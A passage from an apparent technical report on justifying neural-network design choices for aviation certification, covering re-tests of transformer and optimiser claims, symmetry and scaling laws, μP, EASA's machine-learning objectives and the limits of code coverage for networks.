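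Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 modifications, most of them recent, on a model with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the baseline with three seeds to measure how much its score varied by chance. Its average score over 12 language tests was 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But if none of the modifications worked, 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues had two successes left, Softpick and HybridNorm.

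Zhao and colleagues then scaled the model up to three billion weights, with 28 layers instead of 24. HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its signals, now failed to train with any of three seeds. They attributed the failure to a known instability that grows with depth. Among the versions that finished training, Softpick fell from first place to sixth, though it still beat the baseline, and a combination that had been seventh came first.

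The modifications did better on the larger model than the paper's title suggests. The seven promising candidates that finished training all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and each gained more than it had at the smaller size. However, all seven comparisons use a single run of the larger baseline, so an unlucky seed in that run would have inflated every gain.

### Convolution or attention for images

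The runway developer's choice between convolutional and attention layers has a similar history. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them much like words. After pre-training on about 300 million images, vision transformers reached the same accuracy as residual convolutional networks with a quarter to half of the computation.

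Some of this advantage came from the training procedure and the age of the convolutional designs. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), later work showed that residual networks reach similar accuracy when developers train them with modern methods. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that an updated convolutional network performed at least as well as transformers of similar size, including after pre-training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues tested the belief that transformers still do better when there is enough data. They pre-trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, using between 400 and 110,000 processor-core hours, and then trained them further on ImageNet. The networks matched the published accuracy of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing, and the best reached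 90.4%. Because the transformer figures came from other teams' reports, differences in tuning could have favoured either side.

Convolutional networks and transformers can also perform equally badly. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested ImageNet-trained networks on pictures showing only fragments of an object's outline. Convolutional networks recognised 32.5% of the objects and transformers 31.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

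Yet the architecture matters on some inputs. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who compared a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size, trained the same way. Unequal training turned out to explain an earlier claim that transformers better resist deliberately manipulated images. But the transformer did better on images unlike the training data, including artificially corrupted photographs, and further tests traced this advantage to the attention layers. For a detector that has to work in fog or snow, this advantage would be a more useful reason to choose attention than any difference in average accuracy, if it also holds for images of runways.

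### Faster optimisers

Optimisers are easier to compare because researchers can keep the network and the data fixed. But *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argued that progress had stalled because the field had no convincing standard way to compare them. It introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark, which measures how long an optimiser takes to reach a target accuracy on fixed hardware.

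*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the first AlgoPerf competition, in which ten teams entered 18 optimisers. Under the main rules, each entry had five tuning attempts per task. The organisers repeated this with five seeds and took the median of the best times. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained networks about 28% faster than a tuned baseline on average over eight tasks. It was the fastest on only two, and took more than twice as long as the quickest entry on a translation task. No entry reached the target on every task.

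Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list many optimisers claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW itself twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Anyone who compared a new optimiser with the unchanged recipe could therefore have credited it with a speedup that tuning AdamW's learning rate would also have produced.

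Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers, adjusting one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the largest speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Muon was the best optimiser when there was less data per weight, but Soap and Kron overtook it when there was more. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two optimisers that do well with small batches. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because Semenov's team trained with much smaller batches, which suited its hardware.

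The better optimisers seem to have a real advantage. In both AlgoPerf and the study by Wen and colleagues, the strongest optimisers multiplied the gradient by a matrix instead of scaling each weight's step separately. But the gain is much smaller than claimed, and a developer would have to check whether it applies to their own model, data and hardware.

### Designs chosen by software

Software produced several of the designs in these re-tests. One was the Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search that repeatedly altered architectures and kept the best. Narang and colleagues included it among the architectures that generally performed poorly. Another was Lion, an optimiser found by an automated search through possible update rules. It supposedly outperformed Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on a wide range of tasks, but Wen and colleagues put it in a group that, after proper tuning, was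 on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. An evolutionary search keeps a variant because it scored well, so its records contain no other reason for the choice.

AI agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code, can now build and tune networks too. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) includes a rubric for grading how thoroughly one such agent, AIDE, tunes hyperparameters. A language model grades the code on a scale from 0 to 3. Code with fixed hyperparameters scores 0. To score 3, the code must search over several hyperparameters in at least ten iterations, validate the results properly and use the best values in the final training.

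This is a sensible way to measure search effort, but it doesn't measure whether the agent had good reasons for its choices. An agent that worked out the right learning rate from a sound theory and used it without trying others would score 0. Agents could help with documentation by logging every run, including the failed ones that people often leave out. They can also explain each choice in writing, but engineers would have to test those explanations as they would a person's.

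### How an apparent advantage arises

A design can look better without being better. Suppose two designs are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies with the seed and the hyperparameters along a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. A researcher trains 50 versions of the new design and five of the old one, and reports the best of each. On average the new design will win by slightly more than half a point. If the researcher had tried 50 versions of both, the expected difference would be zero. (Choosing the best of many runs also makes the winner's validation score too flattering.)

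With few seeds, an advantage can also be luck. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a gain of less than about half a point on their tests could be due to seed variation alone. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on at least five seeds and reporting results on a separate set, so that the results don't favor a setting that only suited the tuning seeds. In the survey by Bouthillier and Varoquaux, researchers typically reported about four results per model and task, and only around half used a different seed for each experiment.

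A single benchmark can mislead as well. Yang and colleagues tested eight methods, most of which researchers had tuned on CIFAR-10. Seven of the eight beat the average random architecture on that dataset, but on the other four, the random architectures won 12 of the 32 comparisons. The choice of measure matters too. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual attention formula with sigmoid attention, the loss on held-out text rose by only 2.4%, but the score on the 12 language tests fell by 16 points.

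Giving every design the same settings removes the difference in tuning effort but introduces another bias. Wen and colleagues found that Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so a comparison that uses 0.1 for both favours AdamW. Fixed settings will often favour the established design, because people chose them to suit it. Some of the modifications that failed in the two transformer studies might therefore succeed with their own tuning.

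### What the re-tests imply for a developer

One reading of this evidence is that the reasons people give for a design are often unreliable. A paper that proposes a new kind of layer usually also explains why the layer works. If the improvement came from tuning, the explanation doesn't account for it, and a developer who cites it in a safety argument is relying on an effect that may not exist. The average accuracy that the runway developer measures on fresh test images is still valid, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the design works. But an unreliable explanation undermines any expectation that the same design will work on another task or at another size, so HybridNorm's success at 24 layers would have been a poor argument for using it at 28.

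The evidence also suggests that many designs do about equally well. If so, the lack of a design theory reduces average accuracy only slightly, and a developer who picks a well-tried network out of habit will probably lose a percentage point or two at most. This supports sceptics who doubt that the choice of design deserves so much attention. However, it applies only to designs that experts have already narrowed down, since sigmoid attention shows how much a bad choice can hurt performance. Small differences in accuracy can also be large differences in error. The worst of the 214 random architectures misclassified 3.82% of the images and the best 2.44%, so the worst made about 57% more errors.

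Both readings can be true. If most reasonable designs perform alike, then most claims that one of them is superior must be wrong or exaggerated. But under either reading, average accuracy depends very little on rare inputs. Suppose a runway detector's test set has 10,000 images, and ten of them show a low sun reflecting off a wet runway. A detector that fails on all ten loses 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the average change that Yang and colleagues saw from a new seed. Engineers choose between designs by validation score, and on that score this detector could easily tie with or beat one that handles the glare.

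## Partial theories that do predict something

Partial theories can guide some design choices that developers would otherwise settle by trial. A symmetry in the problem can determine how a layer's weights should be arranged, and developers can use runs on small networks to predict how large a bigger one should be. Another theory describes how to adjust the learning rate as a network gets wider.

### Symmetry and shared weights

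If the runway moves 20 pixels to the right in the image, the four corners in the detector's output should also move 20 pixels to the right. Mathematicians call a function with this property equivariant. In symbols, a network f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the set.

Suppose the detector's first layer takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, and produces 64 maps of the same size, each recording where some pattern appears. In a dense layer, every output has its own weight for every input. With 150,528 inputs and 3,211,264 outputs, the layer would need about 480 billion weights, which would take up nearly two terabytes. If each output instead depends only on a 3 by 3 patch of the image, it needs 27 weights, and the layer needs about 87 million. If all the positions in a map also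 share the same 27 weights, the layer is convolutional and needs only 64 × 27, or 1,728 weights.

The cut to 87 million is based on a guess that small patches are enough at this stage. The cut to 1,728 follows from the symmetry, because a layer of weighted sums can be equivariant to shifts only if it uses the same weights everywhere (ignoring the image's edges). So the developer can derive this part of the design from a requirement, as NASA's checklist called for. The symmetry doesn't determine the number of maps, the patch size or the number of layers. Many networks keep only every second position between layers, which makes the symmetry approximate.

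### Learning the symmetry from data

A developer can also leave the symmetry out of the architecture and let the network learn it, usually through data augmentation, which adds shifted or rotated copies of the training examples. The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, a network that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). According to *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), the AlphaFold 3 team found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used augmentation instead. Yet an equivariant design seems natural for this task, because rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry.

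Using simulated collisions between solid objects, Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. When training data were scarce, the equivariant network did much better, but data augmentation closed the gap if the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes over the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network still had about half the error at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. However, the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently, and two networks with the same nominal budget could differ tenfold in training time. The largest language models at the time took about 10²⁵ operations to train, far beyond the range of the experiment.

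Later studies of molecules disagree about large networks. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Using ten times the computation reduced the error by about 28% for the network without built-in rotational symmetry and by about 60% for the one with the most detailed built-in symmetry, so the gap between them widened as computation increased. Adding a term to the first network's loss that penalized breaking the symmetry didn't make its error fall faster with computation.

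On the other hand, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained an ordinary transformer with a billion weights on molecules from the same collection. Its accuracy was competitive with that of a physics-based network given the same training data and computing budget. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell off roughly with the square of their distance, as electrostatic forces do, although nobody had built this in. The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different types of network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found plain transformers unstable on this task, so their network without symmetry instead passed messages between neighbouring atoms.

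The newest evidence favours learned over built-in symmetry. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trained an unconstrained transformer with an objective that encourages equivariance. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports that a network without built-in symmetry matched or beat published reference models while needing less computation to run, and that larger versions broke the symmetry less. The remaining violations had little effect on most of the quantities the network predicted.

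For verification, though, learned and built-in symmetry differ even when they give the same accuracy. A symmetry guaranteed by the architecture holds for every input, including untested ones, but testers have to measure how closely a learned symmetry holds, and they can do that only on the inputs they try.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The usual form is

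L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (small units of input, such as pieces of words). E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. A, B, α and β come from the fit.

Developers use the formula to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. Training a transformer takes about 6ND operations, so for a fixed budget C, doubling N means halving D. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and it follows that the best size grows as

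N ∝ C^a, with a = β/(α + β).

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the exponent a at about 0.73 for language models. With ten times the computation, a model should then have about 5.4 times the weights but train on only 1.9 times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of about 0.5, which calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, the recommended model sizes diverge by a factor of five. Hoffmann's team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and did better on most tests.

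Later work has mostly supported Hoffmann's figure but corrected some details. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues showed in 2024 that one of the three fits in Hoffmann's paper didn't match its own data and had implausibly narrow error margins. Their corrected fit agreed with the other two. In the same year, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and traced its difference from Hoffmann's to three causes. Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training, and not adjusted the optimiser's settings to the size of the network. Much of the apparent effect therefore came from tuning, as it did in the optimiser re-tests.

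The exponent also varies outside language.

| Source | Networks and task | Exponent a | Weights for 10 times the computation | Data for 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Transformers, language | 0.73 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Transformers, language | about 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Ordinary transformer, collisions | 0.29 | 2.0 times | 5.1 times |
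| Brehmer and colleagues | Equivariant transformer, collisions | 0.68 | 4.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Four architectures, molecules | about 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

A developer who applied the language rule to the collision task would therefore choose the wrong balance for either transformer. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture. The exponents may depend on the structure of the data, the architecture and the optimiser, so developers have to measure them.

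Scaling laws can predict well once they have been measured. Kreiman and colleagues fitted one to networks with 5, 30 and 90 million weights, and it accurately predicted the performance of a network with 306 million. The runway developer could do something similar by training on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 images and extending the curve. If the error fell as D^−0.3, for example, halving it would take about ten times as many images, which is useful to know before paying for more flights. But the developer would be reusing the same few images many times, and scaling laws are less reliable when data is repeated. Brehmer and colleagues found no convincing formula for networks trained this way. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their data, the law no longer held for the unconstrained network after many passes, though augmentation restored it.

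### Learning rates for wider networks

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules concern the size of a network, while a different theory explains how the learning rate should change as the network gets wider. At the start of training, a neuron's weights are random, so the terms in its sum over n inputs partly cancel and the total grows only as √n. Developers compensate by making the starting weights proportional to 1/√n.

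A training step doesn't have this cancellation, because it tends to move all n weights in directions that push the total the same way. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so the total changes by about ηn. If the network becomes four times as wide and the learning rate stays the same, each step moves the neuron's total four times as far, and training can become unstable. The remedy is to reduce the rate in proportion to the width:

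η = η₀ × (n₀/n)

where n₀ is the width of a small reference network and η₀ is the best learning rate for it.

Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this reasoning to the whole network. It also makes the output layer's starting weights smaller than usual, in proportion to 1/n, so that the hidden layers have to change more during training. Otherwise, a very wide network can fit its data while its hidden layers hardly change, and it learns no new features of the input. Simon and colleagues report that every scaling under which training has an effect and does not diverge leads, at infinite width, either to this outcome or to feature learning. Most tasks require feature learning, so the theory implies that μP is the better choice.

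Under μP the best value of η₀ stays nearly constant as the width changes, so a developer can find it on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. The formula then lowers the rate applied to the hidden weights as the width grows. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training it once. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used the same method. They tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size on networks with about a million weights, settled on a rate of 0.001, and used the formula for wider versions. At four times the width, the rate for the hidden weights would be 0.00025.

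The mathematics behind μP describes infinitely wide networks. Real networks are finite, and their width is usually far smaller than the size of their dataset, so transfer works only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly and roughly determine the best settings, but they say the theory doesn't yet fully explain the method's success. The theory also gives less guidance on depth. There are two reasonable ways to scale down each layer's contribution as layers are added, but they lead to different trained networks, and nobody knows which is more important to study.

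Simpler rules relate the learning rate to batch size. With plain gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate and halving the number of steps leaves training nearly unchanged. With Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. If the runway developer went from 32 images per step to 128, they would multiply the learning rate by four with plain gradient descent and by two with Adam. Neither rule gives the right learning rate for the original batch size, so the developer still has to search for it.

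### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think these results are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to start from the basic equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check, as the branches of mechanics do in physics. They also aim to greatly reduce the need for hyperparameter tuning.

The five lines of evidence include the theory of hyperparameters and simple laws found by experiment, such as scaling laws. Another such law concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In a simple bowl with curvature s, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at each step, the sharpness typically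 rises to about 2/η and stays near there. Theorists can now explain why it stops there, but not fully why it rises in realistic networks.

Simplified networks provide further evidence because mathematicians can solve them exactly. For instance, a deep network without activation functions provably learns the strongest relationships in the data first, and ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones. Infinitely wide or deep networks also give exact results. Simon and colleagues say that many theorists believe real networks approximate infinite ones, though no one has stated this belief precisely or proved it.

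The remaining evidence is that different networks often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on different tasks can also develop similar internal representations, but how similar they appear depends on the measure. If the similarity is real, a theory would not have to treat every architecture separately. This would fit the finding that many well-tried designs perform about equally well.

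### Whether such a theory will come

Sceptics point out that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop, that deep learning has only recently become successful, and that experiments are now cheap and quick and many more people are working on the problem. Some object that large language models are too complicated, but Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole, and μP is a fair example. Others object that a theory of weights and gradients would miss a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues accept that researchers will need to study networks at several levels, much as biology and psychology exist alongside physics.

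Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think it needs both, since the no-free-lunch theorem implies that learning succeeds only because real data have some structure. Finally, some expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that human experts will probably stay involved for some time, and that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

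*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted online, argues that the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer thinks the research has mostly explained facts that were already known. The reviewer treats μP as the exception, but says engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a simple model. Engineers working on language models, the reviewer reports, have not found the academic theory useful. The review also objects that learning mechanics doesn't try to explain the algorithm inside any particular network, and so could not serve as a rigorous auditing tool.

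μP's simple derivation is arguably an advantage, since an assessor can follow it. The objection about auditing is harder to answer, because an assessor has to approve one particular network.

### Average-case predictions and safety evidence

Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics prioritizes accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. This is a reasonable choice because worst-case results such as Blum and Rivest's theorem have described real networks poorly.

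Safety requirements, however, often concern rare cases, such as glare off a wet runway, which hardly affect an average. A scaling law could correctly predict the runway detector's average error even if one image in 10,000 produced an error of 500 pixels. At ten images a second, a three-minute approach involves 1,800 images. If the large errors occurred independently, about one approach in six would include at least one.

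Engineers avoid this problem with the beam formula by using a yield stress that nearly all of the steel exceeds and then adding a safety factor. An average-case theory of networks could support a similar margin if it also predicted how widely errors vary across inputs, including the largest errors. Scaling laws predict only the mean loss, and none of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list is directly about rare errors.

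## Requirements, traceability and test coverage

### Links between requirements, code and tests

Under DO-178C, the software standard that American and European aviation authorities accept, developers refine requirements in stages. High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Traceability links connect each stage to the next, so a reviewer can start from any line of code and find out why it is there.

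Some requirements don't come from the level above. Suppose the altimeter that feeds the landing-gear warning sometimes gives a single false reading, and the developers decide that the horn should sound only after three readings in a row below 500 feet. The system engineers never asked for three readings. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, which, despite its name, means one that does not follow directly from a higher requirement, or that adds behaviour beyond it. The developers have to explain why it exists and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

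They have to do this because a programmer may not see how a small decision affects the aircraft. At ten readings a second, the rule delays the horn by up to 0.3 seconds, in which an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute loses three and a half feet. Nobody would object to that, but if the developers had chosen 100 readings, the delay could reach ten seconds and the loss nearly 120 feet, and the safety engineers would want to know.

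Testers write their tests from the requirements, and the design assurance level sets how much structural coverage the tests must reach. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At level A the testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning has two conditions, and three tests are enough for level A: below 500 feet with the gear up, above 500 feet with the gear up, and below 500 feet with the gear locked down. The horn should sound only in the first test, because changing either the height or the gear position alone silences it.

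Suppose a programmer has left in a line that silences the horn whenever a maintenance switch is on. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on, and the coverage report lists the line as never run. The developers must then add the missing test, write the missing requirement or deal with the line, usually by deleting it. Structural coverage therefore checks for behaviour that nobody requested, as well as for gaps in the tests.

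### Where the chain breaks for the runway detector

EASA adapted this scheme to machine learning in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which gives applicants objectives that are not yet binding rules. We can use it to trace the runway detector's five-pixel requirement from the top of the chain to the bottom.

| Step | What the developer records | Link to the steps above |
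|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Corners within five pixels, in the stated conditions | Follows from the accuracy the aircraft needs to land |
| ODD and data requirements | Ranges for distance, light and weather; image resolution; labelling accuracy | Mostly traceable, with expert judgement |
| Design choices | 50 layers, ReLU, a learning rate of 0.001 | Trial results only |
| Weights | Tens of millions of numbers | Repeatable from the data and settings, but no weight has a known purpose |
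| Model description | The layers and weights in their final form | Exact copy |
| Flight code | Routines that multiply, add and compare | Traceable line by line to the model description |

A programmer can implement a described network as exactly as any other formula, and testers can check that the version on the aircraft gives the same outputs as the trained one. An assessor who looked only at the code and the model description, at the bottom of the traceability chain, would find no gaps.

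Traceability breaks higher up, between the requirement and the model description. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that people can't interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. If the gear warning fails at 499 feet, an engineer can inspect the line of code that compares the altitude with 500. If the detector places a corner seven pixels off, there is no corresponding line to inspect. The usual remedy is to add images and retrain, which may change every weight.

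EASA does require another kind of traceability, which covers data and training. Applicants must trace each dataset back to its source through every intermediate step, keep data and tools under version control, and provide evidence that training is reproducible. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that this helps engineers find the root causes of anomalies, such as a batch of images from a misaligned camera. But these records only show which data and settings produced the detector, not which part of it meets the five-pixel requirement.

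EASA also expects that some requirements on the architecture and training settings will not trace to any higher-level requirement, and it treats these as derived requirements. The applicant must validate them and report them to the safety assessment. A requirement such as "the network shall have 50 layers" is therefore formally acceptable if someone justifies it.

The justification for using 50 layers is weaker than the altimeter's, though. The warning software waits for three readings because false readings come singly, which an engineer can check from altimeter records without running the software. The developer chose 50 layers because 50 scored better than 18. EASA also wants reviewers to establish which function each derived requirement supports, so that they can see how serious a failure would be. The number of layers affects all of the detector's outputs, as does almost every other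 entry in the developer's table of design choices, so this review can't separate the critical choices from the harmless ones.

### What EASA asks about design choices

Two of EASA's objectives deal directly with design choices. LM-01 requires the applicant to describe the model's architecture, including any sub-models. LM-02 requires the applicant to capture requirements for the model, including its model family, learning algorithm, activation functions, loss function, weight initialization, hyperparameters and expected performance. The planning documents should describe how the applicant selected and validated these requirements.

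Neither objective calls for a derivation from the problem. The closest requirement is that applicants describe how the loss relates to the performance metrics. This is useful because the two can easily diverge. Suppose the runway developer trains with squared pixel distance. A detector that puts every corner six pixels off has a mean squared error of 36 and never meets the five-pixel limit. A detector that is exact on three corners out of four and 14 pixels off on the fourth has a mean squared error of 49, yet places three-quarters of its corners within the limit. Minimising the loss would therefore favour the first detector. An assessor can spot this problem before anyone trains a network.

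Under another objective, LM-07, the applicant should choose a model family complex enough to fit the data but not so complex that its results vary greatly from one training set to another. EASA adds that an applicant may prefer a simpler model if it performs well enough, since simpler models are usually easier to train and explain. This advice is sensible, but it comes from classical statistics, and large networks often generalise better than classical theory predicts. In any case, the applicant measures both the fit and the variation by experiment.

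The rules differ for borrowed networks. If an applicant buys a finished model and uses it without retraining, LM-02 does not apply, so nobody has to specify requirements for its activation functions or hyperparameters. The applicant must still describe the architecture, and analyse and deactivate any functions of the model that the system doesn't use. A developer who retrains a borrowed network, as the runway developer does with ResNet-50, must also analyse its unused functions. In ordinary software, deactivating a function means blocking entry to its code. The runway developer has removed the layer with the 1,000 ImageNet outputs, but earlier layers may still respond to fur or bicycle wheels, using the same weights they use to respond to runways. Nobody has a list of these responses or a way to switch them off one at a time.

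After Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA opened a consultation in November 2025 on NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents these specifications as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the paper's scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where people may be remote or absent.

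EASA's summaries of the two documents mention no change to what applicants must provide about design choices. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August, and EASA (2026) still described it as proposed in a paper for a September conference. Issue 02 is therefore still the latest completed version.

### How one team justified an architecture

In February 2026, Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, published *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, which applies some of EASA's objectives to PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Conventional systems of this kind look up the advice in precomputed tables that are too large for most avionics hardware. PYCASX compresses the tables into two neural networks, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal ones.

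Werner and colleagues could derive much of the operational design domain (ODD). For instance, the vertical network has to handle height differences of up to 10,000 feet. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, so the gap can close at up to 10,000 feet a minute, and the system looks ahead by at most 60 seconds. An assessor can check this by hand, and if the maximum rate changes, it's clear how the limit should change.

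They give no comparable calculation for the networks. They write that the ODD influences the architecture only through the type of data collected. The function and the requirements have a major influence, but the choice of a suitable architecture depends on how well the candidates perform across experiments. Werner and colleagues list LM-01 among the objectives they consider. In their closing assessment, they count eight of eleven requirements as completely fulfilled, but the assessment has no row for LM-01.

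An applicant who followed this example would submit a description of the architecture and a record of the comparisons that led to it, which seems to be all that LM-01 and LM-02 require. A weak justification is also less of a problem for PYCASX than for most systems, because the original tables contain the right answer for every entry and engineers can compare the network with all of them. Werner and colleagues describe Safety Net, a design that combines the networks with small lookup tables so that no information is lost. With such a design, a poor architecture would use more memory but would not make the system less safe. The runway detector, by contrast, has no table of right answers for every possible image.

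### Data as part of the specification

Validation, which examines the requirement itself, has a different problem. The five-pixel limit is precise enough, but nobody can fully define "runway" as a condition on pixels. A definition such as "a pale four-sided shape with straight edges" would include some car parks and exclude snow-covered runways.

The labelled images make up for the missing definition by giving the network examples of runway corners. They also settle cases that the written requirement leaves open, so reviewing the labels is partly a review of the specification. Some runways, for example, have pavement before the painted line that marks where landing aircraft may start to touch down. If the people labelling the images mark the start of the pavement, the detector will learn to report that, and it will pass its tests because the test images are labelled the same way.

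The ODD completes the specification by stating which images the detector must handle. EASA asks applicants to list the ODD's parameters and, where possible, trace them to the operating conditions of the wider system. The list should also include conditions that matter only to the network, such as contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. Experts in the aircraft system and in machine learning then review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

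An applicant can judge whether the data are complete by dividing each parameter into intervals and counting the images in every combination. Suppose the runway developer uses ten intervals for distance, five for sideways offset, five for height relative to the correct approach path, four for the height of the sun, four for its direction, three for visibility and four kinds of runway surface. That makes 48,000 combinations, so 8,000 images could fill at most a sixth of them. The developer must either collect many more images or argue that some combinations don't matter.

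EASA also describes principal component analysis, which projects the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot where large gaps become visible. But it cites results from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, which indicate that applicants must assess the data's completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert work.

A developer needs data to be both representative and complete, which are separate requirements. In a representative set, conditions appear about as often as they do in service, so a low sun on a wet runway might account for one image in a thousand. A complete set needs enough such images to test the detector properly. If the developer collects extra ones, the average error on the whole set no longer estimates the average error in service unless the developer corrects for them.

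Counting also works only for parameters that somebody has thought of. EASA concedes that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images" and suggests adding a statistical test of whether a whole set of images resembles the expected ones. Such a test might detect an unfamiliar kind of terrain, but somebody still has to decide which images to expect.

The assumptions behind an ODD need the same scrutiny. Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research, and also set the GPS error to zero. These simplifications are reasonable for a demonstration, but in service a pilot might take five seconds to react, during which two aircraft converging at the maximum vertical rate would come 833 feet closer. Data could cover this ODD perfectly and never include a late reaction. Only someone who questioned the assumed reaction time would find the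 problem, and questioning it doesn't require a theory of network design.

### Why one image can cover all the code

The detector's flight code is a short program that goes through the layers in turn and does the same arithmetic for every neuron, so the same lines run for every image. Almost any image also gives some ReLU neurons a positive total and others a negative one, so it exercises both outcomes of the comparison with zero. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can give 100% coverage.

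Coverage would still be 100% if the image showed a cat, or if the weights were random. The gear warning's behaviour is written into the decisions in its code, so tests that cover those decisions also test the behaviour. But the detector's behaviour comes from its weights, which the program treats as data.

Testers could count each neuron's comparison as a separate decision, but they would then have far too many combinations to cover. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns of positive and negative neurons, and an image network has many thousands of neurons.

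### Neuron coverage and its replacements

Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a compromise in *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage. For a test set T and a threshold t,

NC(T) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

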